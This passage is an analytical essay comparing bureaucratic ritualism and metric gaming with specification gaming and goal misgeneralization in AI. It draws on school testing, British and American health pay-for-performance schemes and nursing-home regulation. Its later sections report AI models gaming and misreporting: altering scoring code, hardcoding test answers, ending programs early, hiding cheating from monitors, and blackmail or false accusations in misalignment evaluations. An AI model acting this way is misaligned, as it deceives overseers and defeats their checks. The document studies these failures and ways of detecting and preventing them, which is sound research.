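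Later studies found similar results. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues) compared large gains on the state's own test with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an independent test with low stakes for schools. Fourth-grade pupils in Texas improved significantly more in mathematics on the national test than pupils elsewhere, but less than they had on the state test. The state's reported gains therefore seem to have been partly real and partly inflated. In Kentucky, teachers attributed early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge, according to *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996).

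The most recent national estimate is smaller. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared state tests with NAEP from 2009 to 2024 and found that state scores rose faster, by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The two trends were still closely correlated (an estimated 0.74 to 0.83), so state tests clearly measured some real progress. The researchers say the gap may come from teaching to the test or cheating, but also from differences in what the tests cover.

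A gap between scores on two tests can also look like a failure to generalize. The pupils learned to answer the kind of questions on Test B and did worse when the questions changed. The teachers may have been gaming the metric, but the pupils faced a distribution shift. Their lower scores resemble a capability failure more than a misgeneralized goal, since nothing suggests that the pupils wanted the wrong thing.

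### Hidden checks on coding models

Developers can look for task gaming in much the same way, by giving a coding model some automated tests and hiding others. A program written only to pass the visible tests will usually fail the hidden ones.

Suppose a model's programs pass the visible tests on 90 of 100 problems, but only 60 of those 90 also pass the hidden tests. Some of the 30 failures may be ordinary bugs in situations the visible tests did not cover. If 10% of the programs that pass the visible tests without gaming them fail the hidden tests, the developer should expect at most nine failures from ordinary bugs, which leaves at least 21 suspicious programs. Like Jacob and Levitt's formula, this gives a minimum number of programs that game the tests but does not identify them.

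The hidden tests must check what the user asked for. The model must also be unable to read or change them, because METR found that leading models had altered the code that scored their work.

Azarbal and colleagues checked more directly in their perfect-labels experiment by using a wrong test case. Only a program with a special case could pass it, so they did not need to allow for honest mistakes. The measure and the purpose disagreed in this test case, and building such a case is also the way to find a misgeneralized goal under the one-to-one match.

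Penalizing a model for visible signs of cheating can teach it to hide the cheating, because hiding it avoids the penalty just as well as stopping does. A drop in detected cheating may then mean only that the monitoring has become less reliable.

### Where the predictions fail

Gaming can be too rare to show up in ordinary cases. In METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 cheated often on research tasks but in fewer than 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. An inspector who checked 30 random runs from each set would almost certainly find cheating on the research tasks, but about 80% of the time would find none on the software tasks. A clerk who closes files without reading them only before a holiday would be equally hard to catch.

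A misgeneralized goal can also become easy to find. If a flood destroyed half the town's paperwork, half of all claims would be exceptional. Five random audits would fail to include one only 3% of the time, even though the clerk would be just as attached to the rule as before. How easily an inspector finds a failure therefore depends on how often the proxy and the purpose disagree.

The most serious difficulty is rewarded ritual. Under compliance pay, the ritualistic clerk gets a perfect score, so the office's measure reveals no problem. If exceptional claims are rare, an audit of ordinary claims reveals no problem either, even when the inspector judges them by the office's purpose. Yet this clerk's conduct counts as specification gaming under the scoring test used by Langosco and colleagues, and the one-to-one match implies that specification gaming will show up in ordinary cases. The inspector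 has to look for exceptional claims, just as with the clerk under outcome pay.

Friedl and colleagues identify a similar danger in AI training. They prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible both in training and in any new situation will give the answers the evaluator would approve instead of reporting its honest beliefs. Nobody can detect this from the evaluator's scores, because the system agrees with the evaluator even when the evaluator is wrong.

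Finding an exceptional case therefore does not show where the error came from. The inspector also has to work out how the training reward would have scored the same conduct. This separates a faulty reward from faulty generalization, provided the reward is defined precisely enough to apply to a case it has never scored.

The unified view suggests a different test: repeatedly comparing the proxy with the purpose as the pressure to score well increases. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils after Chicago attached more serious consequences to the test in 1996. This fits what the unified view predicts for metric gaming. To support the whole view, ritualism would also have to increase with pressure, which is unlikely for a rule like the one about utility bills.

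For the view that machine learning lacks a term for ritualism, the best test is whether someone who needs an output can use it when it meets every instruction. Researchers would also have to know how the developers trained the model to rule out the failures that existing terms describe.

| Test | Expected result | View supported |
|---|---|---|
| Audit ordinary cases by a second measure of the purpose, then build cases in which the proxy and purpose disagree | Gaming appears in ordinary cases, while ritualism and misgeneralized goals appear only in the built ones | The two pairs match one to one |
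| Find ritualists and gamers, then score their conduct by the reward they were trained on | Each group contains some who score well and some who score badly | The two distinctions cut across each other |
| Compare the proxy with the purpose as pressure to score well increases | The proxy becomes less accurate in all four kinds of failure | All four are one failure of proxies |
| Give outputs that meet every instruction to people who need to use them, and examine how the model was trained | Some outputs are useless, although the reward was sound and the task resembled those in training | Machine learning has no term for ritualism |

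## How each view would correct the failure

If metric gaming corresponds to specification gaming and ritualism to goal misgeneralization, each pair has its own remedy. A better measure should end gaming or shift it to whatever the new measure leaves out, but it should make no difference to a ritualist, who was never pursuing the measured figure. More varied experience should correct ritualism, much as moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels helped the agent. It should not stop gaming, because the gamer's trick earns the same score in the new cases.

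On the cross-cutting view, the remedy depends on what caused the error. Under compliance pay, the clerk who insists on utility bills earns a point for each exceptional claim refused. With 50 more exceptional claims, the clerk could earn 50 more points by refusing them, so varied experience would strengthen the habit until the office changed what it paid for.

Under the unified view, the remedy is to put less pressure on the proxy, which should make all four failures less common. If machine learning has no term for ritualism, both of the usual remedies might fail to correct it. A model that fills in every heading of a useless note may need fewer instructions and a clearer statement of what the note is for.

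The one-to-one match also suggests an experiment in which an organization stops paying for a figure but keeps measuring it. A gamer then has no reason to raise the figure, while a ritualist who values the procedure for its own sake should keep following it. Health services in Britain and the United States have done this on a large scale, though not to test theories of ritualism.

### Payments withdrawn from British general practices

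In April 2004, the National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid general practices according to indicators of quality, such as the share of patients with high blood pressure whose last reading was below a threshold. Thescheme began with more than 150 indicators and supplied 20–25% of practices' income. The health service stopped paying for many indicators in 2014. Scotland abolished the payments in 2016, while England kept them.

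Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, used the records of 2,819 English practices to study the 2014 change. Recorded quality fell immediately on all 12 indicators for which payments had ended, and changed little on six for which they continued. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points, and thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points.

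Doctors have to record advice themselves, so after 2014 they may have gone on giving it without writing it down, or they may never have given as much as they recorded. Neither explanation works for the thyroid tests, because a laboratory test updates the record automatically. Minchin and colleagues therefore concluded that doctors had changed some of the care they gave as well as their record-keeping.

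Scotland's decision allowed a comparison between two countries. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared 16 indicators in Scotland and England, allowing for earlier trends. Twelve were significantly lower in Scotland after one year, and ten after three. The size of the fall depended heavily on how the information got into the record:

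| Indicator | How it enters the record | Scotland compared with England after three years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −40.2 |
| Foot screening for diabetes | Staff tick a box | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure at or below 150/90 in patients with high blood pressure | Staff enter a reading | −13.7 |
| Blood sugar below the highest of three thresholds in diabetes | Laboratory result arrives automatically | −5.0 |
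| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | Prescribing software records it | −1.4 (not significant) |

Practices could claim payment for a care plan by ticking a box, without evidence that the plan was complete or useful. The blood pressure figures are also hard to interpret, because doctors can type a reading into their notes, where it helps them treat the patient but does not count towards the indicator. The scheme treats a missing reading as a failure to control blood pressure. If 79 of a practice's 100 patients have controlled blood pressure, and the practice stops entering readings for 14 of those 79 in the right field, the indicator falls from 79% to 65% without any change in the patients' health. The Scottish figure for high blood pressure fell by almost exactly that much between 2013–14 and 2018–19.

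Morales and colleagues gave most weight to treatments and blood sugar, which depend least on how doctors keep records. They concluded that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on the care patients received. They also explained that an earlier study of eight withdrawn indicators had found no decline because the scheme still paid indirectly for seven of them. For example, it no longer paid practices to measure heart patients' blood pressure but still paid them to control it, which they could not demonstrate without measuring it.

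Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, combined results from 11 studies. The table gives the median difference, in percentage points, between the recorded score and the score that earlier trends would have predicted:

| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced (83 indicators, 72 after three years) | +6.1 | +0.7 |
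| Payment withdrawn (31 indicators) | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Never paid for (19 indicators) | 0.0 | −1.9 |

Withdrawing the payments seems to have done more harm than introducing them did good, but the two effects are hard to compare. Many scores were already rising before 2004, and some were close to 100%, so the payments had little room to improve on the trend. Scores were stable when the payments ended, which made any fall easier to see. The two rows also cover different indicators. For 14 groups of indicators with data on both changes, the median was a gain of 1.4 points three years after payments began and a loss of 3.9 points three years after they ended.

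Ho and colleagues also cite more direct evidence of gaming. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings taken at other times of the year, and they clustered at the payment target.

### Bonuses withdrawn from veterans' hospitals

The same experiment had a different result in hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Benzer, Young and colleagues, in *Sustainability of Quality Improvement Following Removal of Pay-for-Performance Incentives*, followed seven measures at 128 hospitals between 2004 and 2010. Bonuses went to regional and hospital managers, who could share them with their staff. The administration ended the bonuses for these measures after two to four years but continued to collect the results. Three of the seven measures show the pattern:

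| Measure | Start and end of the bonus period | Start and end of the period without bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patients received antibiotics promptly | 64% to 82% | 81% to 85% |
| Blood test for heart damage came back within an hour | 74% to 96% | 94% to 92% |
| Heart failure patients received advice on monitoring their weight | 80% to 92% | 91% to 90% |

Six of the seven measures improved significantly while managers could earn bonuses for them, and none fell significantly over the whole period after the bonuses ended. Advice on weight rose in the first year without a bonus and fell in the second.

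Benzer and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the improvement was due to the bonuses. The hospitals also remained under some pressure, because managers and clinicians still saw the results every quarter and the administration published them every year. British practices recorded the figures that determined their own pay, whereas independent reviewers scored the American hospitals from the charts of randomly chosen patients. The reviewers relied on what staff had written in those charts, but the hospitals could not raise their scores just by ticking a box.

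The American bonuses may also have led to more lasting changes. If a manager earns a bonus by changing how the laboratory handles urgent samples, the laboratory has no particular reason to go back to the old system when the bonus ends. But a doctor who earns money by spending extra time on a form has to make the effort again with every patient.

*Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care* summarizes a second study of the veterans' system, by Hysong and colleagues, in which outpatient measures also remained stable or improved, whether or not they carried an incentive. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, however, the review reports that health workers who had lost performance payments were less motivated than those who had never received them.

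### What persistence and decline can show

The clearest decline was in the Scottish care plans. Practices recorded a plan for 64.9% of patients with serious mental illness in 2013–14, but for only 24.3% in 2018–19. An official sincerely attached to the form would have kept completing it, so Merton's kind of ritualism cannot explain most of the plans recorded earlier.

That does not prove the ticks were gaming. A doctor might have spent an hour writing a useful plan because the scheme paid for it, then stopped when the payments ended. That would be ordinary paid work, and the patient would have lost a useful plan. To distinguish this from gaming, someone would have to read the plans written before 2016 and find out whether they had helped anyone.

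Persistence is just as ambiguous. A hospital may still give antibiotics promptly because its staff care about patients, because it has reorganized its emergency department, or because it wants to look good in the next published report. It might even be ritualistic, if staff kept following the procedure where it did no good. The American measures record how often staff took each step, but not whether they understood when to make an exception.

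Another problem with the experiment is that it cannot separate specification gaming from goal misgeneralization in AI systems, because either can persist without reward. If the designers of the boat race stopped awarding points, a trained agent would keep circling, because its weights would not change. METR found that leading models cheated in tests that gave them no reward for their scores. An employee can respond to the end of a bonus the next morning, but a model may keep doing whatever past rewards taught it until someone retrains it.

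A better equivalent would be to let a model learn to exploit a flaw, patch the flaw, continue training and measure how often the model cheats on other tasks. If cheating disappeared everywhere, fixing the reward would have corrected the habit, but if it disappeared only where the patch applied, the model would have learned to avoid one kind of cheating that was no longer rewarded.

### When better pay for one task harms another

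The prediction that gaming will move elsewhere has a basis in economics. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered employees who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Tying pay closely to the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, even if nobody falsifies a record.

Suppose a clerk will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and does not mind how those hours are divided. Closing files takes *f* hours and careful reading takes *r* hours, where:

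*f* + *r* = 40

The office can measure only the files, so it offers a bonus of *b* for each hour's worth of closed files:

pay = salary + *b* × *f*

Any bonus gives the clerk a reason to set *f* at 40 and *r* at 0. Without a bonus, the clerk has no reason to object if a supervisor asks for 20 hours of each. If careful reading is essential and nobody can measure it, a fixed salary may be better than even a small bonus. A clerk who cared about applicants would still do some reading, but a larger bonus would mean giving up more pay to do it.

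The British scheme provides some evidence of this effect. On 19 indicators that the scheme never paid for, recorded quality matched earlier trends after one year but was 1.9 points below them after three. For nine simple tasks, such as taking measurements, the shortfall was 4.3 points. Patients also reported slightly worse continuity of care. But Ho and colleagues found some evidence of "halo effects", in which paying for a task with one group of patients led doctors to do it more often for other groups.

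A scheme that people game can still do some good. Hospital admissions potentially preventable by good primary care fell faster for conditions the scheme covered than for others, and the difference reached 7.7% by the third year, though other policies may have contributed. Deaths from the covered conditions did not fall faster than in comparable countries.

The economic argument therefore supports the unified view's proposal to reduce bonuses when important work is hard to measure. It does not support smaller bonuses as a cure for ritualism that earns no bonus.

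### Detailed rules and broad standards in nursing homes

If bonuses are not the problem, an office might change its rules. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) studied ritualism, in Merton's sense, in the inspection of American, English and Australian nursing homes. Inspectors had required staff at one American home to add goals to each resident's care plan. The staff added goals that were easy to meet, such as having a resident smoke in their room on only three days a week. The home remained one of the worst the researchers saw.

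By 1986 the United States had more than 500 federal standards for nursing homes, and most states had at least as many of their own. The number had grown partly because owners complained that vague standards let inspectors treat similar homes differently, and consumer groups thought such standards were impossible to enforce. Legislators could please both by dividing one broad standard into several narrow ones. Australia adopted just 31 standards in 1987, including one that required a "homelike environment".

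Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, report that they expected the Australian standards to be hopelessly unreliable. To check, they sent an experienced nurse into each of about 50 homes at the same time as the government's inspectors. The nurse and the inspectors first rated the home without discussing the standards or knowing each other's ratings. The reliability of the total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency, and rose to 0.96 after the two sides compared their evidence. They agreed about the homelike environment in 88% of homes before this comparison and 94% after it.

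Three American studies found much less agreement about which rules a home had broken:

- When state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 homes about a month apart, they agreed on 8% of the 437 deficiencies.
- When two teams inspected 21 homes in Tennessee a day apart, the second team cited only 25% of the rules that the first had cited.
- When two teams visited 13 homes at the same time, both cited 58% of the deficiencies.

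These percentages make the contrast look larger than it is, because they exclude the rules that both teams thought a home had met. Suppose two teams check 100 rules and each finds ten violations, four of them the same. They share only four of the 16 violations that either team found, or 25%, but they give the same rating on 88 of the 100 rules. The Australian figures include agreement that a home had met a rule.

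The contrast remains, though. For the homelike environment, agreement was still high (0.77 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect) after correcting for chance agreement. American raters were also fairly consistent when they had less to check. In a Wisconsin project, teams using only 11 criteria had a reliability of 0.78, but their ratings had little relation to the number of deficiencies government inspectors had cited in the same homes.

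The researchers accompanied inspectors on more than 100 visits to find out why. Nobody can check a thousand rules in one visit, so American inspectors looked for serious problems, searched for a rule to report each one under, and then marked most of the other rules as met without reading them. One inspector estimated that they repeatedly used about 10% of the state rules. An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards one at a time, and had to give the home its reasons for each rating.

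Detailed rules encouraged both metric gaming and ritualism, which the one-to-one match treats as separate failures. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could game the metric by wheeling sleeping residents into the room. In a New York study, a nurse saw that a resident with a pressure sore was getting poor care. The evaluators treated her finding as an error because the protocol told inspectors to judge the sore from the resident's chart. An inspector who relied on the chart would have followed the procedure without serving its purpose, which is ritualism.

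A benefits office could similarly stop requiring a utility bill and instead ask clerks to satisfy themselves that each applicant lives in the town and has not already claimed. A fire brigade's report and a letter from a shelter might well be enough. Some clerks would be more lenient than others, but the Australian results suggest that regular discussion of difficult cases could keep their decisions reasonably consistent.

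Training and discussion may have mattered as much as the wording of the standards. About 93% of Australian directors of nursing had attended a course on them. Consistency between inspectors also does not guarantee good care, since two inspectors can agree and both be wrong. Broad standards did not end ritualism either. Braithwaite and colleagues found that Australia's later requirement that homes show "continuous improvement" was often ritualistic, and they thought Australia closed too few bad homes. Their work makes a good case against excessive detail, but it compares countries that differ in many other ways.

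A broad standard would not help every ritualist. Crozier's clerk, who follows rules to avoid blame, might find it frightening because it offers less protection when a decision goes wrong. The clerk would first need to know that supervisors will forgive honest mistakes.

### Varied training for AI agents

The second remedy, varied experience, has had a cleaner test in machine learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the agent that trained in 25-step episodes and kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Another agent trained in 100-step episodes, which gave it practice in a world without monsters. Both were tested in 200-step episodes. The second agent behaved almost identically to one trained in 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

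The reward was the same throughout. The agent trained for 100 steps had never experienced an episode as long as the test, but it had encountered the situation that mattered. This result fits what the one-to-one match predicts for goal misgeneralization, and it suggests including a few cases involving house fires in clerks' training.

Learning from experience can be slow or come too late, as another of the paper's examples shows. An agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It learned continuously, with no separate training period. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement served both the goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. In a version where the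 forest could not regrow once it was gone, the agent never recovered.

The agent eventually corrected its mistake because its reward fell when the trees disappeared, but a benefits clerk may never hear what happened to the people they refused. Even if the clerk finds out, those people will already have gone without money, so it is better for clerks to practise on invented cases.

Varied cases do not help if they all contain the same flaw. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a language model on 103 different programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass every problem by ending the program before the tests ran, or by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

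### Permission to cheat during training

Jose and Stastny were mainly interested in what else such models learn. In earlier experiments, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people, cooperate with malicious users and undermine oversight. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

Patching the flaws in advance is an effective way to prevent cheating. When Jose and Stastny trained separate models on a version of the problems without the flaws, the models did not learn to cheat and showed little misalignment. This result does not show how to correct a model that has already learned to cheat, and developers cannot patch flaws they have not found.

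A second method, inoculation prompting, is meant to keep a model that cheats in training from misbehaving more widely. During training, the developers tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it has less reason to treat its cheating as evidence that it disregards what people want. A supervisor might similarly ask trainees to test the office's software by closing practice files unread. The trainees would learn how to close files this way without learning that the office tolerates dishonesty.

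The researchers tested the models for misalignment in three ways. An automated auditor put them through 101 scenarios, another test gave them a chance to use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and a third let them falsely accuse a colleague of breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat without the special instruction became more misaligned. Models trained with the instruction also cheated, but they scored about the same on these tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

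Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same belief in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this, since it defended the idea in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. The researchers then trained it on the flawed programming problems without an inoculating instruction.

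| Training | Misalignment score in each run (higher is worse) |
|---|---|
| Flawed problems only | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Documents, then flawed problems | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The documents made the outcome worse. All four runs in the second group scored higher than all five in the first. If the documents had made no difference, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 126, or about 0.008. Part of the gap existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made it more likely to interfere with monitoring.

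Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character, and that a relatively small amount of further training could not undo this. Documents that created a new association did work. A model was trained on documents stating that systems which cheat on tests tend to judge actions by their consequences. After it then learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions more often.

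The experiment used one model and one set of programming problems, and larger or better-written collections of documents might have worked. Inoculation prompting may not work elsewhere either, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Even so, the experiment suggests that a course on the purpose of an office's rules might not cure ritualism, because clerks could learn to explain that purpose perfectly and still refuse the next applicant without a bill.

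Inoculation prompting also doesn't fit well with the idea that each pair has its own remedy. It leaves the flawed reward in place and adds no new kinds of problem, yet it can change how a model behaves in other situations. How a learner interprets its own behavior seems to matter too, along with the reward and the range of cases.

### Rules that teach self-protection

In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic applied a similar idea to rules. The company generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, partly because training a model on a narrow rule may affect its broader understanding of itself. Anthropic's example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when discussing emotional subjects, even in unusual cases where this does not serve the person. A model trained on that rule might learn to care more about covering itself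 than about meeting the person's needs.

This resembles Crozier's account of the clerk who follows instructions to avoid blame, except that the model would have learned self-protection from the rule, not from fear of a supervisor. Anthropic presents this as a risk, not an experimental result. If the risk is real, training on a wider range of emotional conversations would not remove it if developers still rewarded the recommendation every time. They would also have to reward the model for recognizing when the recommendation does no good.
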